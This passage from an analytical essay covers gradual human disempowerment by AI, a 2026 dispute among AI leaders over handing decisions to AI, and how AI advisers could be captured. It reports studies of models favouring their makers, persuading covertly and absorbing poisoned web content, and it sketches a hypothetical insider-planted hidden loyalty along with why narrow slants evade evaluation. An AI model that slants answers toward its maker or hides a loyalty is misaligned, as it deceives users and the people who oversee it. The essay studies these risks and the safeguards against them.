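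AI could also drive people apart. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes a future in which people withdraw into separate bubbles, each filtered by its own AI systems. Both dangers could occur together, with opinion becoming more uniform within each group and more divided between groups. An afternoon's brainstorming experiment can't show which effect would be stronger after twenty years.

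### Gradual disempowerment

Losing skills, failing to check and thinking alike are all easier to reverse while people still have the power to change course. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this power without any AI system seizing it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
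2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more of these roles. Competition pushes organisations to use it, because those that keep slower human managers fall behind.
3. Institutions then have less reason to meet people's needs. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies might come to resemble an oil-rich state that can afford to ignore its citizens.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Wealth from AI buys political influence, for example, and culture made by AI changes what voters ask for.
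5. Eventually, people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Good advice to each person doesn't solve a collective problem. A company's AI adviser might correctly say both that automation is weakening everyone's position and that the company will go bankrupt if it alone holds back. This answers the objection that people with well-aligned AI systems could ask for warnings and advice long before the last step, and would have to ignore that advice for years.

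Critics can also point out that people don't need jobs to have power, since pensioners keep their votes and property after they stop working. But the laws that protect pensioners depend on institutions that still need human voters, officials and police, and the argument is that this will change. I find the early steps of the argument more convincing than the last one. Competition does push organisations to automate, but the claim that people would lose influence permanently is much more speculative, and no country has automated enough of its work to test it.

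### Would decision tools speed this up or slow it down?

Forethought thinks that forecasting, scenario planning and better public information could help people avoid gradual disempowerment. A forecaster could estimate how much a government will still depend on income tax in ten years, which would give voters time to respond. Coordination tools more directly address the competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI. If a confidential auditor could confirm that rival companies were all keeping people in charge of certain decisions, none of them would be at a disadvantage for doing so.

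Tools that act in people's place have the opposite effect. If AI delegates generally get better results than AI advisers, as they seemed to in the chip-trading games, competition will reward those who let AI decide. The same company might use an AI forecaster to predict the problem and a delegate that makes it worse, so longtermists who treat "decision tools" as one category could end up funding both. Funders could favour tools that leave people able to understand and refuse what the AI proposes, though these may sell less well.

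### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately hand decisions to superintelligent AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once AI clearly prevents more deaths than human decision-makers do, refusing to use it becomes irrational or even unethical.

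Mills also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said in a February interview that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Mills also included Amodei's remark that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

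Rival executives had already spoken out against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, says the industry has reached a "silent consensus" that AI will sideline people. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks people share this view because they find the outcome inevitable, not because they think it is good.

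Amodei rejected the Axios report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also said unnamed rivals were using phrases like "human control" to position themselves while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

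Not everyone accepted the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any AI company has a workable alternative to a handover, and sees none except not building superintelligence.

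Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is real, and the remark about life-critical cases is consistent with it. But the distinction doesn't address the argument about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control because AI completes more and more tasks, even though nobody voted to let it govern. His rivals' statements don't address it either, since their companies are automating the same tasks. Amodei comes closest when he says people should keep meaningful supervision over AI that builds new AI.

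### Designs meant to preserve judgement

Developers could design tools that exercise their users' judgement. Researchers have tested several such designs, mostly on students, and Walker and colleagues report mixed results:

| Design | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users answer before they consult AI | 42 American undergraduates | They found the AI less credible than students with unrestricted access did |
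| Students attempt the task before they get AI | American students beyond school age | No significant gain in learning |
| Software decides whether and when to allow AI | University students in Spain | Better reading scores than with unrestricted AI, but about the same as with no AI |
| AI gives hints before answers | 199 American college students | Worse scores than with immediate answers and explanations |
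| AI gives hints and withholds answers | Turkish high school students | Better exam results than with an ordinary chatbot |
| Students must get three answers in a row right before moving on | American middle school students with an AI tutor | A gain on the material they had practised |

Asking for the user's view first is a sensible way to reduce blind trust in AI, but people who trust AI less do not necessarily judge better. Making people work for an answer is not always best either. The American college students learnt more when the AI gave its answer and reasons immediately, perhaps because a good explanation can teach as well as persuade.

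Regular practice without AI is the most direct remedy for skill loss, yet nobody appears to have tested it over several years. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience, but these are still only an idea. A hospital could start by switching off its AI software for a random tenth of colonoscopies, which would keep doctors in practice and measure their unaided skill, though some patients would lose the benefit of the software. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, the hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations before the fall and 800 after it. It could therefore monitor its doctors as a group but not individually. A cabinet that makes a few dozen major decisions a year could not measure a decline in its own judgement this way, so its members would need to practise on forecasting questions that resolve quickly.

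## Could companies, governments or other groups capture the tools?

A company, government or other group captures a tool when it controls the tool and shapes its output to serve the group's own interests. A captured tool could forecast wars and harvests well, and so earn its users' trust, while giving slanted answers to the few questions that matter to whoever controls it. As people trust a tool more, groups have more to gain by capturing it.

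### Developers that favour themselves

Developers can capture these tools most easily, because they choose a model's training and instructions. In July 2025 the AI researcher Simon Willison found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

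Other favouritism is too slight to notice in a single conversation. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used other AI models to score how favourable the answers were. They compared how each model treated its own maker with how it treated rivals, and adjusted for how damaging each story was. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means a model always defends its maker and always condemns its rivals. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek 0.08, Anthropic 0.05 and OpenAI 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism.

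These scores can't show whether the bias is deliberate. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or cause the same bias by accident, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the bias without any such cause. The newest models from all four companies were the least biased, which could mean that developers are fixing the problem or that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

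Bias about AI itself is a bigger concern for longtermists. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and changed only which company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. In another test, a user with a job offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited one particular paper, which tends to favour moving, in 50 per cent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 per cent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about half of its answers about the Anthropic offer, while other models almost never did. Betley and colleagues developed most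 of the tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

Models may also favour the AI industry as a whole. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models predicted salaries about 10 per cent higher when a job's title was changed to an AI-related one and every other detail stayed the same.

None of these experiments covered the danger of an AI takeover, so they don't show that any company has trained its models to understate it. This is still hypothetical, but companies would have a strong motive to do it if an honest forecast might lead governments to stop their work.

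### Advertisers

ChatGPT has carried adverts beside its answers since early 2026. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, describes a preliminary study of 50,000 prompts in which adverts appeared on 25 to 30 per cent of commercial queries. Diaz Ruiz and Turner (2026), in *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots*, warn that sponsorship could come to influence the answers themselves, but a developer that secretly sells favourable answers is so far hypothetical.

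Sellers can already influence AI answers indirectly by paying the websites that AI systems consult. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, reports on a study of 106,758 citations in AI shopping answers. About a quarter of the cited pages disclosed affiliate links or other paid ties. The study's author sells article placements, and so benefits if companies believe such pages matter. Companies could still use the same method to influence a ministry that asked an AI adviser which company had the best safety record.

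### Governments

Governments can use the law or their spending power to influence AI tools. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covers only what the government buys, but a developer that wants the contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everybody than to maintain two versions.

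The pressure is well documented, but its effect on American chatbots is less clear. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had not changed much as politics in Washington shifted. Quizzes would not reveal every change a government might want, because a model that never raises a forbidden subject can still give balanced answers on all the others.

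### Outsiders and insiders

People outside a company can fill the web with material for its models to learn from or look up. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time when asked about those claims. The test could not show whether the chatbots had learnt the claims in training or found them online when asked.

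Control over a model's sources can be enough to change its advice. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study of nearly 500 American election races in which Grok, drawing partly on conservative sources, recommended the Republican 92 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's model leaned towards the Democrats. Without access to the web, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases.

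An insider could also train a model to secretly serve one person or faction, which would be harder to detect. Suppose a defence ministry's AI adviser gave excellent advice except when officials asked whether a certain general was loyal. Ordinary tests would probably never include that question. Nobody appears to have publicly reported a hidden loyalty like this in a widely used model. The nearest public case was much cruder. In May 2025, after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed at once, but they would not have if the change had affected only a few relevant answers.

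### How much does covert influence achieve?

The best experiment on hidden persuasion found a very small effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

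Velez and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence that it works outside experiments. These are good reasons to doubt that a general chatbot could covertly change a nation's views in a few months.

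They are weaker reasons to trust a specialised adviser. A minister who asks an AI forecaster about a treaty has chosen the subject and is already paying attention to the forecaster, so the slant would affect every relevant answer instead of an occasional remark. People may also resist an AI's arguments less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine.

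Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the effect would accumulate over years. If every eight weeks added another percentage point and none of the effect faded, opinion would move by about 6.5 points in a year and 32 in five years. If each effect faded before the next one built up, the total would stay near one point.

An adviser can also change a decision without changing anyone's convictions. Suppose a minister pauses any AI project with more than a 10 per cent risk of a serious accident, and the true risks of different projects are spread evenly between 0 and 30 per cent. If an adviser understated every risk by two percentage points, the minister would wrongly allow projects whose true risk is between 10 and 12 per cent, or one project in fifteen. All of these mistakes would favour the developer.

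Experiments on personal decisions support the same conclusion. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested 233 people on choices about purchases and personal conflicts, and concluded that manipulative AI could steer those choices. Tools that write for people can also alter what a group appears to think. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had nine models draft or polish social-media posts and examined how the models shifted the opinions expressed. An AI facilitator that shifted participants' statements in the same way could tilt a public consultation even if it persuaded none of them.

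### Trust lock-in

A captured tool would be hard to replace because of trust lock-in, in which an early tool keeps trust it may not deserve. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. Forethought describes two ways this could go wrong. Somebody with an agenda could build a tool that only looks neutral. A less sinister but perhaps more likely possibility is that a mediocre tool could become popular first and then produce answers that favor it over its rivals.

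Existing models do a little of this. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked their own makers' products 0.2 places higher on average than benchmark scores justified. That advantage is tiny, but influence over whether users leave can build up. Suppose 20 per cent of a poor tool's remaining users would switch to a better one each year. After ten years, only 11 per cent would remain. If the tool persuaded three-quarters of those would-be leavers to stay each year, 60 per cent would remain.

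In a piece of speculative fiction, the researcher Ozzie Gooen imagines how false beliefs could become permanent even if AI systems did what their users wanted. By 2028, people on the American right and left, management consultants and technical academics each have their own AI system for reasoning. Evaluations show that the academics' system is the most accurate, but few people care, and a partisan rival becomes skilled at making its own users distrust the academics' system. People then let their systems bet against one another. At first the accurate system wins, and the losses push some of the others closer to the truth on questions that can be settled soon. But on deeper questions the groups drift further apart, because each system gets better at keeping its own believers. The systems compete hardest for people who have not yet chosen one. Once nearly everyone has chosen, people hand their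 resources to their systems, which bargain with one another over how to use the universe.

The scenario shows why losing bets might not be enough to correct people. Someone with false beliefs about next month's inflation loses money, but someone with false beliefs about what is worth doing with a distant galaxy may never lose anything because of them. The scenario's weakest assumption is that hardly anyone escapes. People do leave political movements and religions, often because of friends, children or personal experience that no adviser controls. An AI system would have to weaken those influences for decades, and the evidence on persuasion doesn't come close to showing that it could.

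### When some people have better tools

A tool can serve its users faithfully and still concentrate power if only a few people have it. Forethought calls this epistemic power concentration. Whoever has the best tools uses what they learn to gain money or political influence, then uses some of those gains to stay ahead. Suppose two funds start with $100 million each, and a better forecaster lets one earn 10 per cent a year while the other earns 7 per cent. After 20 years the first has $673 million and the second $387 million. The gap would be larger if the richer fund also bought more computing power and improved its forecaster.

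Competition makes it harder for any one group to capture the tools. General models have been catching up with specialised forecasters within months, and traders who act on a good forecast move the market price, which reveals part of what they know. A lasting lead therefore depends on secrecy, or on computing power that others cannot afford. AI companies have both, since they can use their best models before anyone else. If AI progress speeds up sharply, even a lead of a few months could span the period when governments make their most important choices.

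Quality may also differ between rich and poor users of the same product. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) studied who sees adverts on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. If adverts ever influenced the answers, users on those tiers would get more slanted advice than users who pay more.

80,000 Hours expects the most powerful groups to get better technology by default, and thinks spreading it more widely may take dedicated effort. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden adds that timing matters as much as how widely the tools spread, and that if they are powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties should get them at about the same time so that each can check how the others use them.

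### What the safeguards would catch

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | A slant that runs through many similar answers | A slant that appears only for rare topics or particular users | Yes, mostly as one-off studies |
| Open and auditable systems | Secret instructions and poor sources | A loyalty inside the model that inspectors cannot yet read | Partly: some developers release their models or instructions |
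| Published rules for behaviour | Clear breaches of a company's promises | Vague rules, and breaches that nobody tests for | Yes, at some companies |
| Competing tools with different backers | A slant that serves only one backer | A slant they all share | Yes for chatbots, less so for specialised tools |
| Wide access | One group's private advantage | Capture of a tool that everybody uses | Partly: the best models often reach insiders first |
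| Public-interest developers | Slants that come from the profit motive | Pressure from donors or governments | Yes, on a small scale |

Independent evaluation works because testers can ask thousands of questions, while a user sees only a few answers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a slant with a flip test that swaps the developer's name for a rival's, they need roughly this many pairs of answers:

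number of pairs = (2.8 × σ / b)²

Here b is the average slant and σ is how much the difference between paired answers varies by chance. If b is 2 percentage points and σ is 7, about 96 pairs are enough. But if the same 2-point slant affects only one question in a hundred and the testers don't know which, b falls to 0.02 points and they need about 960,000 pairs. Evaluation that works well for finding general favouritism can therefore easily miss a well-hidden loyalty, unless somebody guesses what the loyalty concerns.

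Finnveden suggests another test, which could catch an AI adviser that misleads people with true statements. Testers would let people discuss a subject with the AI and then quiz them on related questions. If those people did worse than people who had not used the AI, it would be misleading them, even if a fact-checker found no errors. The test works only where the testers know the answers.

Users can sometimes prevent bias themselves by hiding names from the AI. Betley and colleagues had AI agents choose the best of several answers, which were all written by the same model but labelled with the names of different models. The agents favoured some names over others, but the bias disappeared when they were instructed to load only the questions and answers, without the names. A ministry comparing two companies' safety plans could hide the companies' names in the same way, though the text of the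 plans might still reveal them.

Published rules are useful only if somebody checks them. OpenAI's rules forbid its assistant from steering users to pursue an agenda of its own, and Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to privilege the company's interests when helping users. Finke and Casper found favouritism in both companies' models but not in Google's or Alibaba's, although they found no public statement from Google or Alibaba about manipulation or conflicts of interest. They also see a tension in Anthropic's rules, under which Claude should be even-handed but also careful about causing the company legal or reputational harm through its own actions. They suggest adding an explicit requirement to be impartial about the developer and to disclose the conflict of interest.

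Disclosure helps people resist persuasion by chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing people a chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy questions tested, while a simple label did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning also gave some protection. But the people behind a captured tool would not volunteer its purpose, and a bias from training would not appear in its written instructions. xAI began to publish Grok's instructions after the South Africa incident, yet the researchers in the 2026 election study saw additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests, according to Begeek. An auditor would need to confirm that the published version was complete.

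Users can compare competing tools to notice when one is slanted, and Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use systems from more than one company. Finnveden suggests that groups with different politics could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the systems converge. Agreement between a left-wing and a right-wing system would be good evidence against party bias, but not against a bias in favour of AI, which both might have learnt from the same data. Competition can also reward tools that users like but that distort their judgement. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues for offering people several AI voices, but it cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them away from reality or from their own values. People also may not compare the tools available to them, as in Gooen's imaginary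 society, where many tools compete but each person listens to only one.

Public-interest developers have less reason to slant a tool. Forethought thinks this matters because a builder's incentives affect thousands of small choices about design, access and price. But public-interest developers rarely have the computing power of an AI company. One that relies on a single donor or ministry could also face the same pressure as a business that relies on advertisers. Funding from several sources with different politics would reduce that risk.

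The safeguards work best in combination. Evaluators can find a slant more easily if published rules say how the tool should behave and auditors can see its instructions, and their findings matter more if users can switch to another tool. No agency currently inspects the main AI advisers regularly in this way, so the public depends largely on researchers who choose to investigate them.

### Build early or wait?

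A rough calculation can show when an early release is worth the risk of trust lock-in. Suppose a careful developer's tool has a 70 per cent chance of being trustworthy if it comes out now and a 90 per cent chance if it comes out in two years. A careless rival's tool has a 40 per cent chance. Whichever comes out first keeps the market. If h is the chance that the rival gets there during those two years, waiting leads to a trustworthy tool with this probability:

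0.4h + 0.9(1 − h)

That is higher than 70 per cent only if h is below 40 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the developer should wait unless a careless rival is fairly likely to release a tool first. Forethought's argument that some tool will get the early advantage anyway is therefore strongest where rivals are close to releasing one, and weaker for something like a moral adviser, which few companies are trying to build.

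The harm from a bad start also depends on the type of tool. A better forecaster can displace an old one by building up a track record, but a popular misinformation tracker could label its critics as unreliable. Developers of early trackers could make them easier to leave by letting users take their data elsewhere, showing rivals' verdicts beside their own, and having an outside body handle complaints about their ratings. These features would reduce the damage from a bad tracker, which makes an early release easier to justify.
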